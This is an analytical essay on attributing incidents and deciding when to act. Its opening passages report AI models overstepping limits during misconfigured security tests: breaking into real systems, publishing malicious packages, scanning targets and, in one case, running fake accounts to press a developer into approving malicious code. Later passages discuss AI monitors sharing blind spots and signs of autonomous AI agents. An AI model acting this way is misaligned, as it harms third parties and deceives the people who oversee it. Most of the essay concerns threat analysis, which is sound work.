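In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases involving its Claude models. In one, a model reached a working database (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*). In another, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and in a third, one scanned about 9,000 targets.

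The same outside company had built all four tests, and a faulty configuration connected them to the internet, although the models had been told they were in a simulation. The incidents shared this faulty set-up, but nobody had chosen the victims as a group. Someone who saw only the victims' logs might have suspected a coordinated campaign.

The disclosures were closer together in time than the break-ins. Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed break-ins by its own models, and published three cases a week later. In August it found a fourth, which dated from January. An analyst who used the announcement dates would have seen a sudden rise in break-ins that summer.

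Anthropic's search is an example of the alarm problem. The first search covered about 141,000 test records, but missed a set that also had internet access, including the January case. The company then examined roughly 481 million records. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, finding the same four cases and no others of similar severity. About one flagged record in 2.3 million was therefore a break-in of that kind. No human team could have read all the flagged records, but a Claude model reviewing other Claude models may share their blind spots. Anthropic has said it plans an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

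The UK AI Security Institute reported a different kind of case on 4 August. The institute had deliberately given the model Claude Mythos 5 internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The accounts looked like several people, but one system ran them all. Analysts estimating how many people are behind a group of accounts now have to consider that an AI system may be running all of them.

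### An AI system as the hidden actor

These cases justify adding an AI system to the list of explanations when the incidents are digital. Models have entered real systems without permission and used false identities, and analysts can't assign evidence to an explanation they haven't listed, as the German substation case showed. But the probability should start very low, because the models in the Anthropic cases were pursuing tasks that people had set, and in ThreatRoundup's account of the FBI notice, people chose the targets and supervised the runs. Almost any evidence would also fit an AI with unknown aims, as with a secretive state, so an analyst should specify what the system would be trying to achieve and how it could have cut a cable or started a border clash.

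Many copies of one model can behave alike without any plan. If a thousand separate agents all steal a password when a task is blocked, their common training is a shared condition, as worn anchor gear might be in a fleet of old tankers. They are following a common plan only if they exchange messages and agree on what to do, or if one directs the rest.

A RAND exercise suggests that who gets the blame could matter a great deal. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called "Robot Insurgency", with 50 places for players, 17 of them filled by current or former US officials. Playing the president's senior security advisers, they learned of a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, with similar attacks reported worldwide. Nobody told them who was responsible until the second round,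 set a week later, when they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had done it and were spreading.

In the first round, the players wanted incompatible responses depending on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they saw an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a coalition that included China. If the cause was a runaway AI, they would need to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. They asked for a way to trace an AI agent's owner quickly and a way to tell an accident from an attack.

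The exercise shows why the distinction would matter but not how likely such an event is, because RAND wrote the cause into the scenario and chose to emphasise loss of control. It also didn't test whether analysts could have identified the cause themselves. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAND has since taken part in similar exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. An exercise in IST's *Responding to the Unknown* mixed signs of lost control at an AI company with signs of foreign interference. That is harder to untangle because a state could steal a model, or steer one that had already escaped.

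Some evidence would distinguish an AI planner from a person using an AI tool:

- *Orders between agents.* Messages sent before the incidents, in which one agent assigns targets to others and no person has asked for them.
- *Activity without an operator.* Attacks that continue, and move to new targets, after police have arrested the suspected operator and the provider has closed the account.
- *Unauthorised copies.* The model running on servers that its developer did not rent, or that the agents paid for themselves with stolen money.
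- *The provider's logs.* Records of the instructions that started each session, which may show a person asking for the attack.

Provider logs are probably the fastest check, but they exist only if the model runs on a company's own service. Attackers who download an open model can delete all records of its activity. Speed, activity at all hours and fluent messages in many languages are poor evidence that an AI acted on its own, because a criminal who leaves Artex running overnight would produce the same signs. A state could also imitate these signs to blame its own attack on a runaway AI.

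## Acting before the cause is known

Investigators may need months to find out who caused an incident, and some cases are never solved. Shops, grid operators and governments have to decide what to do in the meantime. Some measures are worth taking at a lower probability of a common planner than others.

### The decision rule

Let p be the probability of a common planner. C1 is the cost of acting when there is no planner, and C2 is the cost of holding back when there is one, each compared with what the right choice would have cost. The average cost of acting is then (1 − p) × C1, and the average cost of holding back is p × C2. Acting is the cheaper choice when

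p > C1/(C1 + C2)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that patching equipment causes a loss of 1 if nobody is planning more attacks, and leaving it unpatched causes a loss of 20 if somebody is. Patching is worthwhile when the probability that somebody is planning more attacks is above 1/21, or about 5%. Retaliating against an innocent state might cause a loss of 50, and failing to retaliate against a guilty one might cause a loss of 20, so retaliation is worthwhile only when the probability of guilt is above 50/70, or about 71%. The table adds two measures in between, also with invented losses.

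| Measure | C1 | C2 | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch equipment | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Ask the suspected state privately for an explanation | 2 | 10 | 17% |
| Accuse it publicly | 12 | 10 | 55% |
| Retaliate | 50 | 20 | 71% |

In the invented example of a technical trace that an imitator might have planted, the probability of a planner was 66%, which would justify every action in the table except retaliation. Analysts who started with a lower prior reached 27%, which justifies only patching and a private question, while those with a higher prior reached 90%, which justifies all four actions. The same assessment can therefore justify protective measures but not retaliation, so ministers can't judge whether the evidence is "strong enough" without considering which action it is meant to support.

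Patching needs even less certainty than the table suggests, because it also stops imitators. Retaliation needs more, because there must be a real plan and the suspected state must be behind it. If there is a 90% chance of a planner, and a 75% chance that any planner is the suspected state, the chance that the suspected state planned the crises is 67.5%, which is below the threshold.

The rule also considers only two options, acting now and never acting. When p is 90%, immediate retaliation has an average loss of 0.1 × 50 = 5. If a month of forensic work would settle the matter and the delay added a loss of 2, waiting would be better even though p is far above 71%. At 97%, the average loss from immediate retaliation falls to 1.5, so acting now is better than waiting.

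### Iraq and the attacks of 11 September

American officials argued about such a threshold after al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001. The 9/11 Commission (2004) reports that within a day Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, wondered aloud how much evidence the United States would need to deal with countries that might have harboured the attackers, including Iraq, Afghanistan, Libya, Sudan and Iran.

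On 17 September Rumsfeld's deputy, Paul Wolfowitz, wrote that even a 10% chance that Saddam Hussein was behind the attacks should give "maximum priority" to eliminating that threat. Under the decision rule, a 10% threshold for attacking Iraq implies that leaving a guilty Iraq alone would be nine times as bad as attacking an innocent one. Somebody who expected Iraq to strike next with a biological weapon might accept that ratio, but Wolfowitz did not base his 10% on any estimate of the losses a war would cause. With the same threshold, the rule would also allow attacks on all of Rumsfeld's five countries if each had a 10% chance of being the sole sponsor, and at least four of them would be the wrong target.

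Wolfowitz thought the real odds were far higher than 10%. He cited Saddam's praise for the attacks, his record of involvement in terrorism, and theories that Ramzi Yousef, who bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, was an Iraqi agent. Saddam would probably have praised an attack on his enemy whoever was responsible, so his praise is weak evidence that he was involved. His record belongs in the prior probability of his involvement, and the theory about Yousef was also unproven.

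In a memo on 18 September, however, the White House's counter-terrorism office found no "compelling case" that Iraq had planned or carried out the attacks, and noted that Osama bin Laden resented the secularism of Saddam's government. President George W. Bush chose to concentrate on Afghanistan, but still wanted plans for Iraq in case it acted or his administration later determined that it had been involved.

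The 9/11 Commission later found that Iraq and al-Qaeda had been in contact. Bin Laden met a senior Iraqi intelligence officer in Sudan in 1994 or 1995 and reportedly asked for training camps and help with weapons, but there is no evidence that Iraq responded. Iraqi officials later reportedly offered him a safe haven, which he declined. The commission saw no evidence that the contacts ever became "a collaborative operational relationship", or that Iraq helped with any attack on the United States. According to The Washington Times (2004), the commission drew on more than two million classified files and the interrogations of several detainees, so the lack of evidence counts against a joint plan.

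One widely publicised clue was a reported meeting in Prague between Mohamed Atta, who led the September 11 hijackers, and an Iraqi officer. The CIA judged that the meeting probably never happened, according to a Senate committee text on the website Leading to War.

The wording of the finding mattered too. In June 2004 the commission's staff wrote that the contacts did not appear to have led to a "collaborative relationship". The final report in July added "operational", which leaves room for other kinds of cooperation. The commissioners themselves disagreed about whether the staff's version contradicted the administration, according to FactCheck.org's *Bush Contradicted On Iraq & al Qaeda?* As in the 1981 dispute over Soviet "support" for terrorists, a statement about contacts could be true and still leave listeners believing in a joint plan. The Carnegie Endowment (2006) collected such statements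 by officials and concluded that they had implied a link between Saddam and the attacks.

The main official reason for the invasion of March 2003 was Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction, but the alleged link helped make Iraq look like part of the same war. In July 2004, after the evidence for the link had been discredited, more than 40% of Americans still believed that Iraq had played a role in the attacks, according to OODA Loop (2004), a security news site.

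### Other costs of a false accusation

When a government has been wrong once, its later accusations are harder to believe. In August 2013 British intelligence judged it highly likely that Syria's government had killed civilians with chemical weapons near Damascus. Parliament still voted against military action by 285 to 272, and the prime minister, David Cameron, acknowledged that the Iraq episode had poisoned public opinion. Members had other reasons to vote no, so nobody can say how many did so because of Iraq.

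A false accusation can also start a fight with the wrong state or set off violence that nobody ordered, as when a rumour about Mecca led a crowd to burn the American embassy in Islamabad. During the refrigeration attacks of autumn 2026, some cybersecurity experts suspected Russia on 4 November, according to Kommersant's *Politico* (2026), a Russian summary of a Politico article, though specialists admitted that they could not yet identify the attackers. Five days later France blamed Iran for the October wave. If France is right, a government that had retaliated against Russia for that wave would have hit the wrong state.

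Voicing suspicion without firm evidence also helps the accused. Kitson (2026), in *Russia denies involvement in cyberattacks on European supermarkets*, reports that Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov called the allegations ridiculous and said that blaming Russia had become a recurring pattern. The French announcement three days later made his complaint look justified, although it did not clear Russia of the November wave. Moscow can repeat the complaint the next time it is accused, even if the accusation is correct.

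Some people welcome the blame. The pro-Russian groups that claimed the refrigeration attacks without evidence got headlines such as the Odessa Journal's *Pro-Russian Hackers Claim Attacks on European Supermarket Refrigeration Systems*. A state that people blame for every fire and power failure looks more powerful than it is, which helps it intimidate its neighbours without further effort.

The accusation may also end the search for the cause too early. If German police had settled on a foreign state after the first two substation attacks, they might have paid less attention to a letter from a man who opposed fossil fuels. Technical faults are even easier to neglect, because replacing a worn transformer doesn't feel like responding to an enemy.

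### The cost of missing a real campaign

In October 2014 an ammunition depot at Vrbětice in the Czech Republic exploded and killed two people. Investigators at first suspected careless handling. In April 2021 the Czech government accused Russian military intelligence and named two officers whom Britain had already charged over the 2018 poisoning in Salisbury. Moscow had faced no penalty for the explosion in the six and a half years between. Chatham House's *Europe must admit Russia is waging war* (2021), written after the accusation, argued that Europe's failure to respond adequately convinces Russia it can carry out such attacks without retribution.

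Missing evidence prolonged that delay more than timidity did, since nobody can punish a state for what looks like an accident. But *Wake Up NATO, It's Sabotage*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, suggests that governments may also have avoided pointing to Russia when they had reasonable proof, because some leaders fear escalation.

A planner can exploit the decision rule by keeping each attack small. In *War Without End* (2026), Greene, Kagan and colleagues describe Russian-linked attacks in Europe that the perpetrators rarely claim and that almost never draw decisive retaliation. Each looks manageable, but they argue that together the attacks form a campaign to weaken Europe without provoking a military response.

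Suppose holding back does 2 units of harm per incident and wrongful retaliation does 50. A government that judges incidents one by one needs 96% certainty (50/52) to retaliate, so it will almost never act. If it treats ten incidents as one campaign, holding back does 20 units of harm and the threshold falls to 71%. But adding up the harm assumes that the incidents share a planner, which is uncertain. If only six of the ten do, the harm is 12 and the threshold is 81%. Governments therefore need to judge which incidents share a planner before they add up the harm.

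### Faster blame or more restraint

CEPA has published several calls for assigning blame faster. It complains that police treat sabotage as crime while others treat cyberattacks as technical problems, and that courtroom standards of proof slow the response. Courts need a high standard because they can imprison innocent people, but a government can reasonably accept less proof before warning an ambassador or sharing intelligence with an ally.

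CEPA's *Hesitation Risks Escalation* goes further and recommends attribution by "pattern recognition, not isolated proof", based on repeated methods, targets, timing and intent. A series of proven attacks does raise the probability that the same state caused the next one. But anyone can copy a reported method or target, and investigators have to infer intent. Attributions made this way can also inflate later estimates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that police have proved Russian involvement in 5 of 20 fires, so the prior probability that Russia was involved in a new fire is 25%. If the government blames Russia for eight more of the 20 because they fit the pattern, and records them as established, that probability rises to 13 in 20, or 65%, though nobody has found new evidence.

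In *Europe's Next Catastrophe Will Be No Accident*, Kagan proposes a standing, predictable menu of consequences, from economic pressure to cyber operations, that governments could use quickly. Agreeing on the menu in advance would spare allies from arguing about the response during a crisis. But if the response is nearly automatic, a third state could trigger it by planting evidence. A safer menu would state how confident governments must be about who is responsible before they use each measure.

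European governments have been considering similar steps, including joint offensive cyber operations, faster attribution and surprise military exercises, according to officials and diplomats cited by Politico. Latvia's foreign minister, Baiba Braže, told Politico that a more "proactive response is needed".

One argument for restraint is that the people who carry out these attacks may go beyond what Moscow ordered. The Moscow Times' *Europe's Anti-Russian Sabotage Plans Miss the Real Problem* (2025) notes that hired contractors are hard to control and may not know that Russia is paying them. It also notes that European legal systems demand a high burden of proof, and that the attacks have remained limited in scale, even as German, French and Polish transport and arms production have become more frequent targets.

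Punishment may also change the method without stopping the attacks. In October 2024 the head of MI5, Ken McCallum, said that European countries had expelled more than 750 Russian diplomats since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, most of them spies. He said Russia had turned to proxies to do the spies' work. The expulsions were mainly a response to the invasion and to spying, so they are a poor test of whether retaliation deters sabotage.

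The two sides disagree more about C2, the harm from holding back, than about who is behind the attacks. Greene and colleagues think the main danger is the much greater damage an undeterred Russia could do later. If C2 is 200 instead of 20, the threshold for retaliating falls to 20%. Someone who thinks the attacks will stay small, or that retaliation would not stop them, might put C2 at 5, which raises the threshold to 91%. Evidence about what Russia did after earlier responses might settle this disagreement, but more forensic evidence will not.

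Allies with different thresholds can also stop each other from acting. CEPA's *Fogged Up* imagines Lithuania wanting to strike a Russian base in Kaliningrad while Germany and the United States call for talks, and predicts that their refusal to strike would destroy NATO. The prediction is speculative, but a disagreement over C2 does far less damage if allies have it before an attack.

### Protection without a culprit

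On 5 November 2026, three days after the second refrigeration wave, David Cattler, a senior fellow at CEPA, argued that Europe did not need to know who was responsible before acting. In *Supermarket Attacks* (2026), he calls Russia "a reasonable line of inquiry, but not a conclusion".

The proposal concerns operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes such as refrigeration, water treatment and power supply. Cattler points out that responsibility for protecting it is split between operators, manufacturers, regulators and security agencies, often in different countries, and that attackers can exploit the gaps. He wants governments to share threat information, find weaknesses common to many systems, and coordinate across borders. A Ukrainian translation, *Атаки на супермаркети. Європа не може чекати на російські сліди*, summarises the aim as fixing vulnerabilities now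 and preparing agreed responses, so that small disruptions don't add up and erode trust in basic services.

The decision rule strongly supports the protective part. Cattler describes a Belgian butcher who lost about $17,000 worth of meat. If securing the controller would have cost $500 (an invented figure), it was worth doing at any risk above about 3%. The two waves hit roughly 800 sites, and some 13,000 European systems were still vulnerable afterwards. Sites and systems aren't quite the same unit, but these figures suggest a risk of around 6% in three weeks, whoever the attackers were. None of this advice needed changing when France blamed Iran four days later. Satter and Stargardter (2026), in *French officials accuse Iran of being behind refrigerator hacks*, report that several of the affected units were obsolete or ran outdated software, so the repairs were overdue anyway.

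The proposal gives no grounds for punishing anyone, although its subtitle, *Europe Can't Wait for Russian Fingerprints*, might suggest otherwise if read alone. It also leaves attackers free to look for other easy targets. New passwords on freezers, for example, do nothing about emailed bomb threats. Euronews suggested that ambiguity may be the attackers' strongest weapon. Protection makes ambiguity less useful to them but does not punish them.

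Some protective measures are expensive or cause harm themselves. Diverting an aircraft after every hoax costs a great deal and gives the sender the disruption he wanted, but ignoring a real bomb would kill people. Airlines have to judge each threat by its details, such as whether the sender knows something about the flight that isn't public. Hurried software repairs can cause outages, and extra naval patrols may look like preparation for an attack to the state they are meant to deter.

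Even help for victims works better when responders have some idea who the attacker is, because they can use an intruder's habits to work out where to look for the next hidden access point. In May 2024 the EU's member states agreed on a framework for Hybrid Rapid Response Teams, which can assist a country under attack. *The Attribution Dividend*, from the German research institute SWP, argues that using these teams effectively depends on a shared understanding of the attackers and their capabilities.

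France eventually took both protective and punitive measures. CircleID's *France Blames Iran’s Revolutionary Guards for Cyberattack on 700 Supermarkets* lists warnings about internet-connected industrial equipment alongside a criminal investigation and planned European sanctions. The warnings would have been justified on 12 October, but the sanctions had to wait for the evidence against Iran.

### Limiting the damage of a mistake

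On 15 November 2022, during a Russian missile barrage on Ukraine, a missile killed two people in Przewodów, a Polish village near the border. The Associated Press quoted an American official who said that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland. Poland put some military units on higher readiness and considered requesting formal NATO consultations. By the next day, Polish and NATO leaders had concluded that a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile had probably caused the deaths. Poland dropped the idea of consultations, and the Associated Press withdrew its story.

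The Polish government got through that night without serious harm because it chose steps it could reverse. Reversible measures lower C1, the cost of being wrong. If a government replaces a retaliatory strike with sanctions that lapse after six months, C1 might fall from 50 to 15 and the threshold from 71% to 43%. But milder measures may also deter less. If C2 falls from 20 to 8, the threshold rises back to 65%. Even when a measure is reversible, the other side's reaction may not be. When the Czech Republic expelled Russian diplomats in 2021, Russia expelled a larger number of Czechs and, in Chatham House's account, eviscerated the Czech embassy.

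A direct line to the suspected state allows a government to ask before it accuses. A bare denial proves almost nothing, but the suspected state can also provide details that investigators can check, such as a ship's log, the flight path of a missile or the name of an officer who acted without orders. The line also lets a government explain that its own precautions are defensive. But these lines can fail in a crisis. After the explosion in Przewodów, the top American general, Mark Milley, said his staff had been unable to reach his Russian counterpart.

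Agencies can appoint a dissenter to argue for the explanation that colleagues have neglected. Israel's military intelligence set up such a unit after the surprise attack of 1973. Someone who is only playing the part may have little effect. In an experiment published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared a genuine dissenter with three versions of an assigned devil's advocate, and the genuine dissenter did more to improve the group's thinking. So an agency should choose someone who really doubts the accusation and put that person's reasons in front of the minister. In September 2001 the memo on Iraq reached the national security adviser within a week, but a written objection cannot stop other officials from continuing to press their case.

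Analysts should also write down in advance what would change their judgement, as Heuer recommended, and set a date for reviewing it. When Bush gave the instruction to keep plans in case the administration determined that Iraq had been involved, he identified what would reopen the question but set no condition for closing it. A better statement about a cyberattack might read: "We will withdraw this accusation if another customer was renting the server in September, and we will review it on 1 March whether or not anything new appears." The date matters because officials rarely reopen a case on their own initiative once sanctions are in place.

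Governments can then publish what they learn. After a cyberattack on Poland's energy sector, CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, issued a second report, *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. Investigators had by then traced the attacker's activity to a particular industrial controller with a built-in mobile modem, but it was too badly damaged to yield any data. The report also urges operators to report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks. Reports of unexplained failures can reveal attacks that looked like accidents, and they give analysts the record of genuine accidents needed to estimate a base rate.

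A correction should be as prominent as the accusation, since belief in Iraq's role persisted even after a widely reported official inquiry. Governments should also lift any measures they based on the mistake. Agencies have to correct their own files too, because leaving a withdrawn accusation on the list of past cases will make manipulation seem more likely in the next crisis.
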